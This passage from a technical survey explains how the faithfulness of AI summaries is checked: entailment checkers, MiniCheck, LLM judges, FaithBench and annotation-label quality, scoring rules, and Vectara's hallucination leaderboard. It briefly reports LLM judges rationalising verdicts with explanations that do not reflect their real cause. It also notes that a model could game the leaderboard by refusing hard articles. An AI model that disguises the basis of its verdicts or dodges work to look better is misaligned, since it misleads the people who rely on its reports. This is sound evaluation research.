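The article supports both claims, since eleven people on Tensol and four on placebo were dizzy, so the checker misses the mistake. Too little splitting can also hide a mistake, because a checker may approve a long sentence when only parts of it are correct.

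Retrieval is another source of error, because a program checking a long source usually fetches only the passages that look most relevant to a claim. If a 50-page report gave Tensol's main result on page 2 and the result for older people on page 30, a search for evidence about sentence C might return only page 2, and the checker would miss the exception. Failed retrieval can also make a correct claim look unsupported. When Qi and colleagues ran FActScore on news summaries, it found relevant knowledge for only 55.2% of the names and other entities in one collection and 45% in another.

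The number of checks adds up quickly. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, and comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. MiniCheck avoids most of them by judging a whole sentence at once with a small model. The model, M, gives each pair of a document Dⱼ and a sentence c a score from 0 to 1, and the program accepts the sentence if at least one document supports it:

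maxⱼ M(Dⱼ, c) > 0.5

In one example from the paper, a summary of an interview reported that airlines blame weather and labour problems and that "experts disagree". In the interview, the expert sympathised with the airlines about the weather and blamed them only for the labour problems. This is difficult to check because three of the sentence's four facts are correct, and a checker has to combine remarks by two speakers to find the error in the fourth.

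The researchers created training examples that require this kind of reading. GPT-3.5 split a claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only in combination, and then a document that included all of these sentences. GPT-4 also wrote a version with one of them missing, so that the document no longer supported the claim. A model that looks for a single matching sentence, as the SummaC grid does, can't label both documents correctly.

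The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million weights, matched GPT-4 on a test that combined ten collections, at about one four-hundredth of the cost. It did not need to split sentences into facts first to reach this accuracy. But MiniCheck still uses the highest support score from any document, so one supporting document outweighs any number that contradict the claim. If the Marlin trial's data had been invented, a summary of the trial would pass even if the checker had both the original report and the retraction notice.

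### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that receives the source, the summary and a set of instructions. Let J(D, S) be 1 if the judge calls summary S faithful to source D, and 0 if not. Some evaluators combine K judges and accept the majority verdict:

(1/K) Σₖ Jₖ(D, S) > 1/2

The judge can also receive a list of claims, and the score is then the share it accepts, as in FActScore. Unless the source is too long, a judge can read all of it at once, so it does not depend on finding one matching sentence or on a search for passages. Its instructions can also require it to reject a claim that, like C, omits a condition in the source.

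*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares judges with trained checkers on four collections of summaries. The table gives the average balanced accuracy in per cent. For the prompted models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama), the last column shows the score with the better of two sets of instructions.

| Checker | Claims checked separately | Whole summary at once |
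|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini | 72.1 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 67.1 | 65.8 |
| AlignScore-large | 65.2 | 58.3 |

Splitting the summaries helped the two smallest checkers in the table and hurt the larger ones. The prompted models were given different instructions in the two columns, which may explain part of the difference in their scores, but MiniCheck had no such change and also did better on whole summaries. A plausible explanation is that a small model is less accurate on long summaries, while a larger one can use the context that splitting removes.

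Newer judges do better, but the largest models have only a modest advantage over MiniCheck, a cheap specialised checker. *InFi-Check* compares them on six other collections of summaries and answers, using the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. GPT-5 scored 85.9%, GPT-4.1 and o3 84.8%, and MiniCheck 81.4%.

High agreement with people can also be misleading. In the audit of Google's AI Overviews, people agreed with 98 of Grok's 100 verdicts, but most of the claims were supported, so a judge that accepted every claim would probably have been right about 89 times. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because a judge that accepts every claim scores only 50%.

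### FaithBench

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* to test checkers on errors that are hard to detect. They started with summaries by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Five checkers judged the summaries, and the researchers kept passages for which the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing passages with problems such as stray captions and advertisements, they had 660 summaries of 66 passages.

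Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting unfaithful text, marked each suspicious span of words in a summary. They labeled each span, usually wrote down their reason, and linked the span to any related words in the passage. The annotation tool highlighted passage sentences with a similar meaning, because searching the passage for the same words often finds nothing when the summary is heavily reworded.

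| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unwanted | The passage contradicts it, or it is an unsupported and untrue addition |
| Benign | The passage does not support it, but it is true or reasonable and a reader would accept it |
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is an error |

Each summary received the worst label given to any of its spans. The annotators first worked alone and then discussed their disagreements. In the first round, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, so even specialists overlooked errors that colleagues had found.

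GPT-4-Turbo was the best of the checkers tested, with a balanced accuracy of only 57.7%. GPT-4o scored 56.3%, and three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.5% and 55.0%. The scores are low partly because the summaries were chosen because five checkers disagreed about them, so at least one of the five had to be wrong about each summary. MiniCheck was not among the five, however, and still did little better than guessing. The results apply to difficult summaries of short passages, half of which had between 106 and 380 words, and don't show how often a checker would fail on ordinary summaries.

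### Showing the judge annotated examples

Tamber and colleagues used these annotations to build a better judge, FaithJudge. Before it assesses a summary, FaithJudge receives other summaries of the same article in which people have marked and labelled the unfaithful spans. In the test on FaithBench, it received nine of an article's summaries with these annotations and assessed the tenth.

| Judge | Best result without examples | With nine annotated summaries |
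|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 68.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | 60.8 |

The three larger models improved by 11 to 15 percentage points in balanced accuracy, while the smallest did not improve. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that had unwanted errors and accepted 176 of the 203 faithful ones. A majority vote of several models did worse than o3-mini alone.

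These figures are not directly comparable with those in the original FaithBench paper. Tamber and colleagues used a slightly larger version of the collection, took the majority label instead of the harshest one, and left out benign and questionable cases. With the same type of instructions and no examples, GPT-4o's accuracy was 56.3% in the original paper and 62.5% in theirs.

Part of the gain may come from repeated errors. If several models misread the same sentence of an article, the judge only has to recognise a mistake that people have already marked. This makes FaithJudge useful for comparing new models on a fixed set of articles, but someone checking a summary of a new contract would have no annotated examples to give it. The method also raised balanced accuracy outside summarisation, from 75.1% to 85.1% on descriptions of businesses written from data records and from 81.6% to 85.4%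 on question answering.

When the researchers had the judge label each summary "consistent", "benign" or "unwanted", it still recognised only 10 of the 84 benign summaries and labelled 51 of the others consistent.

### Why true additions are hard to detect

Qi and colleagues had already concentrated on this difficulty in FHSumBench, the collection that contains the two descriptions of Belfast. It has 1,336 summaries in three classes of roughly equal size: correct summaries, summaries with a true addition and summaries with a false one. The researchers built it automatically:

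1. Take a summary that people have labelled correct, or remove the parts they have marked as false.
2. Find a person, place or other entity in it.
3. Look up a one-sentence description of the entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts.
4. Attach this description to make a true addition, or attach the description of an unrelated entity to make a false one.

Each model had to judge whether a summary was faithful to its source and whether it was true. Guessing would give an average F1 of 0.32. GPT-4o scored 0.46 with a simple prompt and also achieved the best result, 0.50. Qwen2.5 stopped improving with size somewhere between 32 and 72 billion parameters.

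True additions were the main reason for the low scores. Unlike a false description, such as one placing Belfast in America, a true one doesn't conflict with the article or with what the judge model learned in training. To detect it, the judge has to check whether the article supports the statement, separately from whether it is true.

Qi and colleagues examined 30 errors that GPT-4o made after reasoning step by step. In 19, it called the summary free of additions, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed that the added description came from the article. In nine others, it called the addition false without enough evidence. The remaining two were reasoning mistakes, such as noticing the problem and then giving the wrong verdict.

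In the best-scoring method, the judge first looked for evidence in the article and decided whether the claim was faithful to it. The judge then identified the missing information, searched a knowledge base for it and decided whether the claim was true. This corrected 11 of the 19 errors, compared with 9 when the judge searched the article and the knowledge base at the same time.

The test is somewhat artificial because most additions have the same form, a description placed right after a name, and a checker could learn to look for that pattern. The judges were also models from 2024 or earlier. But newer judges made the same mistake with the Out-Dependent sentences in VeriGray's natural summaries. An LLM judge may therefore accept sentence E. The older entailment and question-based checkers would probably reject it because they know less about strokes.

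### Checkers that explain their verdicts

A verdict of "unfaithful" gives an editor little help in finding and fixing the error. *InFi-Check* trains small models to check a summary sentence by sentence and give the source evidence, the type of error, a reason and a correction for each sentence. It uses FRANK's error types, except the one for ungrammatical sentences.

GPT-4o and other models wrote the training data by inserting known errors into correct summaries. Two of their nine strategies produced errors that resemble narrowly true claims. One turned predictions into facts, so that "the company forecast growth" became "the company grew". The other shortened a precise term until its meaning changed, such as "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". A checker trained on such examples might learn to reject sentence C, although none of the published error types specifically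 covers missing conditions.

The researchers tested the checkers on 519 items that people had verified. The table shows the percentage of each type that a model identified correctly without seeing an example first. InFi-Checker is the version built on Qwen3-8B.

| Type | GPT-5 | o3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | InFi-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong event or relation | 64 | 80 | 79 | 94 |
| Wrong entity | 57 | 62 | 76 | 92 |
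| Wrong circumstance | 62 | 59 | 59 | 88 |
| Wrong reference | 42 | 44 | 9 | 100 |
| Wrong link between events | 17 | 0 | 27 | 89 |
| Content from outside | 61 | 82 | 87 | 97 |
| No error | 41 | 80 | 81 | 88 |
| **Average** | **49** | **58** | **60** | **92** |

The general models did worst on errors that involve two statements, such as an invented cause. GPT-5 also reported errors in more than half of the correct summaries, although it scored highest on the simpler test of distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones. Identifying the type of an error is harder than detecting one, and a model may detect an error but assign it a different type.

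InFi-Checker was trained on data made by the same procedure as the test where it led, and its lead is much smaller on errors that nobody inserted on purpose. On the human-annotated FRANK summaries, with error types reduced to a yes-or-no measure, it scored 77.2%, compared with 76.5% for GPT-5 and 77.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 after one example. On the six collections mentioned earlier, it scored 83.7%, about 2 points below GPT-5. It is still useful because it comes this close to GPT-5 with 8 billion weights, especially since the full test cost $4.40 to run, compared with $23.90 for GPT-5.

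The explanations also made the checker more accurate. When the researchers left out the evidence, the reasons, the corrections and the sentence-by-sentence format, the Llama version's balanced accuracy fell from 90.9% to 20.6%. Writing the evidence before the verdict seems to make the model compare the texts more carefully.

### Explanations that do not match the verdict

An automatic checker can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) had models replace a short stretch of a correct summary so that it no longer matched its source. Checkers then had to detect the change and explain it. Claude 3 Opus detected 67% of the altered summaries, but its combined score for detection and explanation, the highest of any checker tested, was only 0.49 out of 1.

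The researchers read 350 flawed explanations from various models. In 45.4% of them, the judge attributed the error to an unrelated part of the summary or source. Another 15.4% pointed to missing details instead of the false one. An editor who followed such an explanation would change a correct sentence and leave the error in place. The judges date from early 2025 or before.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) examined whether judges rationalise, meaning they give a plausible justification for a verdict that has another cause. They asked five small open models to pick the better of two summaries or declare a tie. In most tests, the two were paraphrases with the same content, so only irrelevant information could favour either. The researchers varied this information by correctly labelling the summaries as the work of a language model or an older program, swapping the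 labels, or attaching a meaningless badge.

Some judges were shown the swapped labels first and then the true ones. With a simple prompt, they changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries stayed the same. Judges also rewrote their explanations extensively when the labels changed, even if their verdict did not. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B often adapted their explanations to the label they were shown.

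Giving the judges a list of criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, did not reliably help. When the researchers made one summary wordier or more confident without changing its content, judges with such a list shifted towards it by 8 to 14 percentage points, more than judges with the simple prompt did. A stricter procedure worked better:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them.
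2. The notes are locked, so the judge can't change them later.
3. The judge assigns scores using only the notes, and the scores determine the verdict.

Judges using this procedure changed their verdict in 5% to 22% of cases after seeing the true labels, and wordiness or confidence shifted their choices by at most 2 points. They declared a tie between equivalent summaries 82% to 94% of the time, while judges given the simple prompt almost never did.

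The effects were large partly because the judge had to choose between two equally good summaries. It had no strong reason to prefer either, so a label could easily reverse its choice. Checking whether "eleven people on placebo" matches an article depends less on preference. The models were also small, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds. Still, the results are a reason to verify a judge's explanation and to have the judge quote its evidence before it gives a verdict.

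### Looking beyond the source

The mistake in sentence D comes from the source, so no improvement to these methods would make them catch it. A more accurate checker would be more likely to rate D as faithful.

An LLM judge may well have learned in training that high blood pressure rarely causes headaches. But if it uses outside knowledge to reject D, it can also use it to accept E, which is true but not in the article. A judge that goes strictly by the article will accept D and reject E. D is faithful but false, and E is true but unfaithful, so a checker needs to give separate verdicts on faithfulness and truth. Qi and colleagues' two-stage method does this, but they assumed that their articles were correct, so they never tested it on a case like D.

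Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, describe a system that extracts up to ten claims from a news summary and gathers evidence about them not only from the source but also from Wikipedia and the open web. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat then vote on whether the evidence contradicts each claim, and a third model rewrites the rejected claims with as few changes as possible.

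The web would probably contradict the claim in sentence D, while the article would support it. If the two models rejected the claim, the system would correct it without flagging the change. Xie and Ni report that the system made summaries more factually consistent, but they tested it on errors introduced into the summaries, not on errors in the sources.

The table shows how each family would probably handle the four problem sentences if it had only the Tensol article.

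| Method | B: wrong group | C: missing age limit | D: false premise | E: true addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment grid | Caught, since no source sentence supports it | Probably missed, since one source sentence nearly matches it | Missed, since the last source sentence entails it | Caught, since no source sentence supports it |
| Questions and answers | Caught by a question about the number or the treatment, missed by one about the symptom | Missed, since no question mentions age | Missed, since both texts answer "headaches" | Caught, since the article has no answer |
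| Splitting into claims | Caught if B stays whole, missed if it becomes two true facts | Depends on how strictly the checker treats missing conditions | Missed, since the article supports each part | Caught, unless the checker uses outside knowledge |
| LLM judge | Usually caught | Depends on the instructions | Missed if the judge goes only by the article | Often missed, since the judge knows it is true |

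## From single claims to a score, and the human labels behind it

Evaluators have to combine a checker's verdicts on single claims into one score for the summary. They test the checker by comparing its results with labels from human annotators. Both the choice of score and the quality of the labels can change which model or checker looks best.

### The strict rule and the average

Let vᵢ be the verdict on unit i of a summary, with 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. A unit can be a sentence or a single claim, and n is the number of units. There are two common ways to combine the verdicts:

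Strict score = min(v₁, …, vₙ)

Average score = (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n

The minimum expresses the strict rule, since it is 1 only if every verdict is 1. The average gives partial credit.

A careful checker that had only the Tensol article would accept sentences A and D and reject B, C and E. The average score would be 2/5 and the strict score 0. A lenient checker that also accepted C would raise the average to 3/5, but the strict score would stay at 0.

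The average also depends on the size of the units. If the careful checker judged the same summary by its eight atomic facts instead of its five sentences, it would accept five facts, and the average would rise from 0.40 to 0.63.

A lawyer who will rely on every line of a contract summary needs the strict score. That score is less useful for comparing two models that write long summaries, since nearly all the summaries may fail. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) compares automatic scores with the mean of human judgments instead of the lowest one, because the aim was to measure overall faithfulness rather than faithfulness at a single point.

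### Longer summaries fail more often

GPT-5's error rate on VeriGray is about 6% per sentence. If errors are independent, a summary of n sentences has a 0.94ⁿ chance of being fully faithful.

| Sentences | Chance of a fully faithful summary | Expected average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 73% | 94% |
| 10 | 54% | 94% |
| 20 | 29% | 94% |
| 50 | 5% | 94% |

The same model therefore scores much worse under the strict rule when it writes 20 sentences than when it writes five, even if its sentences are just as reliable.

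Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, and the more they cluster, the more summaries pass the strict rule. Suppose 100 summaries, each 20 sentences long, contain 120 unfaithful sentences in total, or 6%. The average score is 94% however those sentences are distributed. If they fill six summaries completely, the other 94 pass the strict rule. If every summary contains at least one, none pass.

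Small samples that people checked by hand for *Averaging Bias* show how much clustering can vary. In one collection, 4% of the texts mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences. In another, which had much longer summaries, 72% did.

### Do annotators follow the strict rule?

Most datasets used to test checkers have one human label per summary, and their users assume that annotators followed the strict rule. *Averaging Bias* tests this assumption. Its hypothesis is that annotators often accept a summary if most of its sentences are faithful, because checking every sentence against a long document is tiring.

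The collections have no human labels for single sentences, so the researchers had five small or medium-sized open models judge each sentence. They computed the minimum and the average of each summary's verdicts, then measured how strongly these two scores correlated with the summary's human label. If the annotators had followed the strict rule and the judges had made no mistakes, the minimum would have matched the human label every time, for a correlation of 1, and the average would have had a lower correlation.

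Each cell in the table gives the correlation for the minimum, then for the average.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
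| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The average did better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, but for only three on AggreFact-CNN and three on DiverSumm. The gaps on AggreFact-CNN were at most 0.02, far smaller than the margins of error. On DiverSumm, the minimum did better for three of the five judges when they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

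Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern. One false alarm in a faithful ten-sentence summary lowers the minimum from 1 to 0, but the average only from 1 to 0.9. The researchers therefore proved that their test works if a judge's error rate per sentence is below a threshold. Below it, the minimum would always correlate better than the average if annotators followed the strict rule. The threshold was 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN, 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and 50% for the other two. The proof assumes that the sentences in a summary are faithful or unfaithful independently of one another.

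To estimate ε, the researchers labelled every sentence in 25 summaries from each collection. The judges' estimated error rates ranged from 10% to 29%, and all were below the relevant threshold. But the samples were small, so the estimates were uncertain. On AggreFact-CNN, the upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals were between 22% and 26%, above the threshold for every judge. On AggreFact-Other, the intervals of at least three judges crossed the threshold. Only 28 sentences from that collection were usable because automatic splitting had produced so many fragments. Judge error could therefore still explain the results on both AggreFact collections.

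The problem with HaluEval is instead that nobody annotated its summaries for faithfulness. HaluEval assumes that the reference summaries of news articles are faithful, and ChatGPT wrote the false versions. The collection gave the clearest statistical result, but it can't show how annotators behave.

The researchers also simulated annotators to test whether a small gap between the correlations rules out lenient labels. Some accepted a summary if at least half of its sentences were faithful, and the rest followed the strict rule. Even with a perfect judge, the average's correlation was only 0.03 higher on AggreFact-CNN when 60% of the labels were lenient. On DiverSumm, there was no gap when 40% of the labels were lenient. The small gaps in the real data are therefore compatible with a lot of leniency, though they aren't evidence for it.

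### Errors behind "faithful" labels

The manual review gives more direct evidence. The researchers looked for summaries labeled faithful that contained sentences all five judges had flagged, then compared a sample of those sentences with the sources.

| Collection | Faithful-labelled summaries flagged by all judges | Sentences reviewed | Confirmed unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 (77%) |
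| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 28 | 22 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 27 | 24 (89%) |

One summary put Barcelona six points clear at the top of the league, but the article said the team's manager was six games away from the title. Other confirmed errors were harmless, such as a leftover link to more Manchester United news. The percentages in the last column apply only to sentences that all five judges rejected, so they don't show how many faithful labels are wrong overall.

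The researchers also split about 10,000 sentences with human labels into roughly five smaller claims each and had the judges check every claim. The average of the claim scores again matched the human labels better than the minimum in all ten comparisons. Of 20 sentences that annotators had accepted but that contained a claim all the judges rejected, nine had a real error. One sentence presented laboratory concentrations as generally valid, although the source limited them to two testing systems. But that sentence came from *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, whose guidelines allow a summary to omit details, so the annotator may have been following the instructions.

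Annotators can also miss an error rather than choose to forgive it. In several parts of AggreFact, people marked incorrect words, and any mark made a summary count as unfaithful. A wrong "faithful" label there probably means the annotators missed an error. The evidence that annotators miss errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that they average.

Either way, such labels can distort a ranking of checkers. Suppose 40 of 100 summaries contain an error, and annotators label 20 of those faithful. A perfect checker would flag all 40. Judged against the human labels, it would be right about all 20 summaries labelled unfaithful but only 60 of the 80 labelled faithful, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. A checker that missed the same errors as the annotators, and no others, would score 100% if it also raised no false alarms. A model trained on these labels could also learn to accept such errors.

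### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Labels can also be too strict. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) re-examined 1,749 statements from 14 collections. Four language models checked each statement against its document. If a model's verdict differed from the human label and its reasoning passed three further checks, two of the researchers examined the statement. This left 344 statements to check by hand, which took about four minutes each.

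They concluded that 117 statements (6.7%) had the wrong label, 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous, and the model was wrong in the remaining 68 cases. One ambiguous case depended on whether a reader knew that "Red Devils" and "United" could both mean Manchester United. Others had vague wording or depended on whether rounding a number was acceptable.

After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous statements, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine checkers, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. On the ambiguous statements alone, MiniCheck had the highest F1, at 30.9%, while o1 scored 9.4%.

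The selection method probably explains part of this. A statement could be relabeled or marked ambiguous only if one of the four large models had disagreed with its original label. Nobody looked for label errors where only MiniCheck had disagreed. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may share their tendencies.

Most of the corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported, whereas *Averaging Bias* found items wrongly labelled faithful. The results are compatible because its manual review covered only items labelled faithful, so it could not have found labels that were too strict. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their combined figure of about 16% to the original collections, because they had already discarded around 45% of the statements as unverifiable or too easy and had balanced the two labels.

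### Hotel summaries

Difficult annotation tasks can make people too strict as well. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short AI-written highlights of hotel descriptions. They paid 124 crowd workers to mark errors in 496 highlights and gave each worker two obvious mistakes to check attention. One was a claim that a hotel in Dubai had views of the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed.

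Experts then checked a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly more than half. The problem was worse for long descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail marked it as unsupported, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function.

An earlier set of 120 highlights had better labels, with about 20 usable judgments per highlight. The researchers compared several automatic scores with the share of people who found an error.

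| Method | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|
| Newer entailment model | 0.67 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L, best version | 0.56 |
| LaBSE (similarity of meaning) | 0.12 |
| Older entailment model | 0.08 |

Counting shared words worked almost as well as the best method. This may be because the highlights were short and an invented attraction usually adds new words. But word overlap would give sentence B of the Tensol summary a perfect score, since all its words are in the article. The comparison also gave the most weight to errors that many people noticed, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well a method detects subtle mistakes.

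Language models were unreliable at locating the errors. GPT-4o marked far too many, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked very few but was usually correct. Both models were released in early 2025 or earlier.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting unsupported content, publishes a leaderboard that ranks models by their "hallucination rate". The current version dates from November 2025 and works as follows:

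1. A model receives more than 7,700 articles, one at a time. It has to summarise each in at most 20% of the original length, without drawing inferences or using its own knowledge.
2. Vectara's checker, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1.
3. Vectara divides the number of summaries that scored below 0.5 by the number of articles that the model summarised.

The rate is therefore a share of summaries, not of claims. HHEM gives each summary a single score instead of taking the minimum or average of separate verdicts. At launch, the rate was 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%.

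These figures are shares of summaries, so they don't mean that more than 10% of what the models wrote was wrong. If HHEM applied the strict rule perfectly and errors were independent, a rate of 13.6% would mean that 2.9% of sentences had errors in five-sentence summaries, and 0.7% in 20-sentence summaries. Vectara also publishes each model's average summary length, which helps when comparing models' rates.

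A model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing to summarise difficult articles, because refusals don't count. Vectara therefore also reports an "answer rate", and its list of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles. Hallucination rates are generally higher than on the old leaderboard because the new articles are longer and harder, so a model with a higher rate on the new leaderboard has not necessarily become less faithful.

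The rate includes the checker's mistakes. Suppose 5% of a model's summaries are unfaithful, and a checker catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the faithful ones. The measured rate would be 13.5% (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1), nearly three times the true rate. The leaderboard uses a commercial version of HHEM, which is more accurate than the freely available one, according to Vectara's *Hallucination Detection Commercial vs Open Source: A Deep Dive*. The articles are private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them but prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts. Tamber and colleagues introduced a second leaderboard based on FaithJudge.

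Vectara's leaderboard measures faithfulness to the source text, though Vectara describes it as a measure of factual accuracy. A correct warning about a false premise might therefore count as a hallucination.

### How short summaries gain an advantage

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, trained small models to write more faithful summaries. They found that longer summaries had lower faithfulness scores, but the paper doesn't give the size of the correlation. A very short summary could score high while telling the reader little.

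The score was the share of statements that the source supported. Because this is an average, length would not affect the expected score if every statement had the same chance of being wrong. The extra statements in longer summaries were therefore probably less reliable, perhaps because they covered finer details. Under the strict rule, longer summaries would be at a disadvantage even if all statements were equally reliable.

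To avoid rewarding short but unhelpful summaries, Lakara and colleagues combined faithfulness, F, with completeness, C:

Balanced score = (C + F) / 2

GPT-4o produced C by comparing each summary with a reference summary and rating its completeness from 1 to 5. Training a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on example summaries mostly improved the completeness of its summaries, which the faithfulness score doesn't measure. Its completeness rating rose from 3.30 to 3.79 and its balanced score from 0.80 to 0.85, while its faithfulness rose only from 0.95 to 0.96.

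A combined score can hide differences between summaries too. A summary that scores 0.6 for faithfulness and has perfect completeness gets the same balanced score, 0.8, as one with 0.8 on both. Someone relying on a medical summary would want to know which kind they had, so evaluators should also publish the two scores separately.

### Labelling claims and their severity

One remedy for unreliable labels is to have annotators judge each claim instead of giving the summary a single label. Annotators then can't accept a summary on a general impression, evaluators can calculate both the strict and the average score, and editors can see what to correct. But this takes much more work, since a ten-sentence summary with about five claims per sentence needs roughly 50 judgments.

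The hotel study shows that detailed labels are not enough if annotators are careless or overwhelmed. Trained annotators, shorter passages and links to the relevant part of the source may help. Annotators should also be able to mark a claim as ambiguous instead of guessing, as FaithBench allows with its "questionable" label. Someone still needs to read the whole summary for errors in how claims are connected, such as an invented cause.

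The strict rule also treats all errors alike, a weakness that severity grades address. Schmidtová and colleagues graded 60 of the marked passages by how a hotel guest might react to them.

| Business impact | Likely reaction | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | No actual error | 32 |
| Low | Unlikely to complain | 13 |
| Medium | Might complain without asking for compensation | 13 |
| High | Likely to ask for compensation, or serious damage to the company's reputation | 2 |

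Only two of the 28 real errors were severe. In the Tensol summary, sentences B and C could affect someone's treatment, while the true addition about strokes in E is unlikely to hurt anyone. The strict rule would reject a summary for any of them. A grade also has to account for who will read the summary.

### Reporting coverage beside faithfulness

Coverage is the share of the source's key points that a summary includes. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) treats faithfulness as precision, which falls when a summary adds unsupported points, and coverage as recall, which falls when it omits key points.

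A good measure of a summary's faithfulness can be a poor measure of its coverage, and vice versa. In *Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context* (2024), an entailment-based faithfulness score correlated at 0.83 with human judgments of faithfulness but only 0.11 with judgments of coverage. A coverage score based on the same method correlated at 0.64 with judgments of coverage and 0.28 with judgments of faithfulness.

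The Tensol article shows why both are necessary. Suppose an evaluator chooses four key points: the size and length of the trial, the benefit in people under 60, the lack of benefit in older people, and the cases of dizziness. In the table, a key point counts only if the summary reports it correctly and with its conditions.

| Summary | Average faithfulness | Strict score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
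| Sentence A alone | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| The article's first two sentences | 1 | 1 | 2/4 |
| The article's first four sentences | 1 | 1 | 4/4 |
| Sentences A to E | 2/5 | 0 | 1/4 |

The first three summaries have perfect faithfulness scores, but only the third states that Tensol failed in older people. The second is a half-truth, and its coverage score shows that it omits two key points.

Coverage depends on which key points the evaluator chooses. If the evaluator left the result for older people off the list, the half-truth's coverage would rise from 2/4 to 2/3, and a summary that never mentioned those patients could get full marks.
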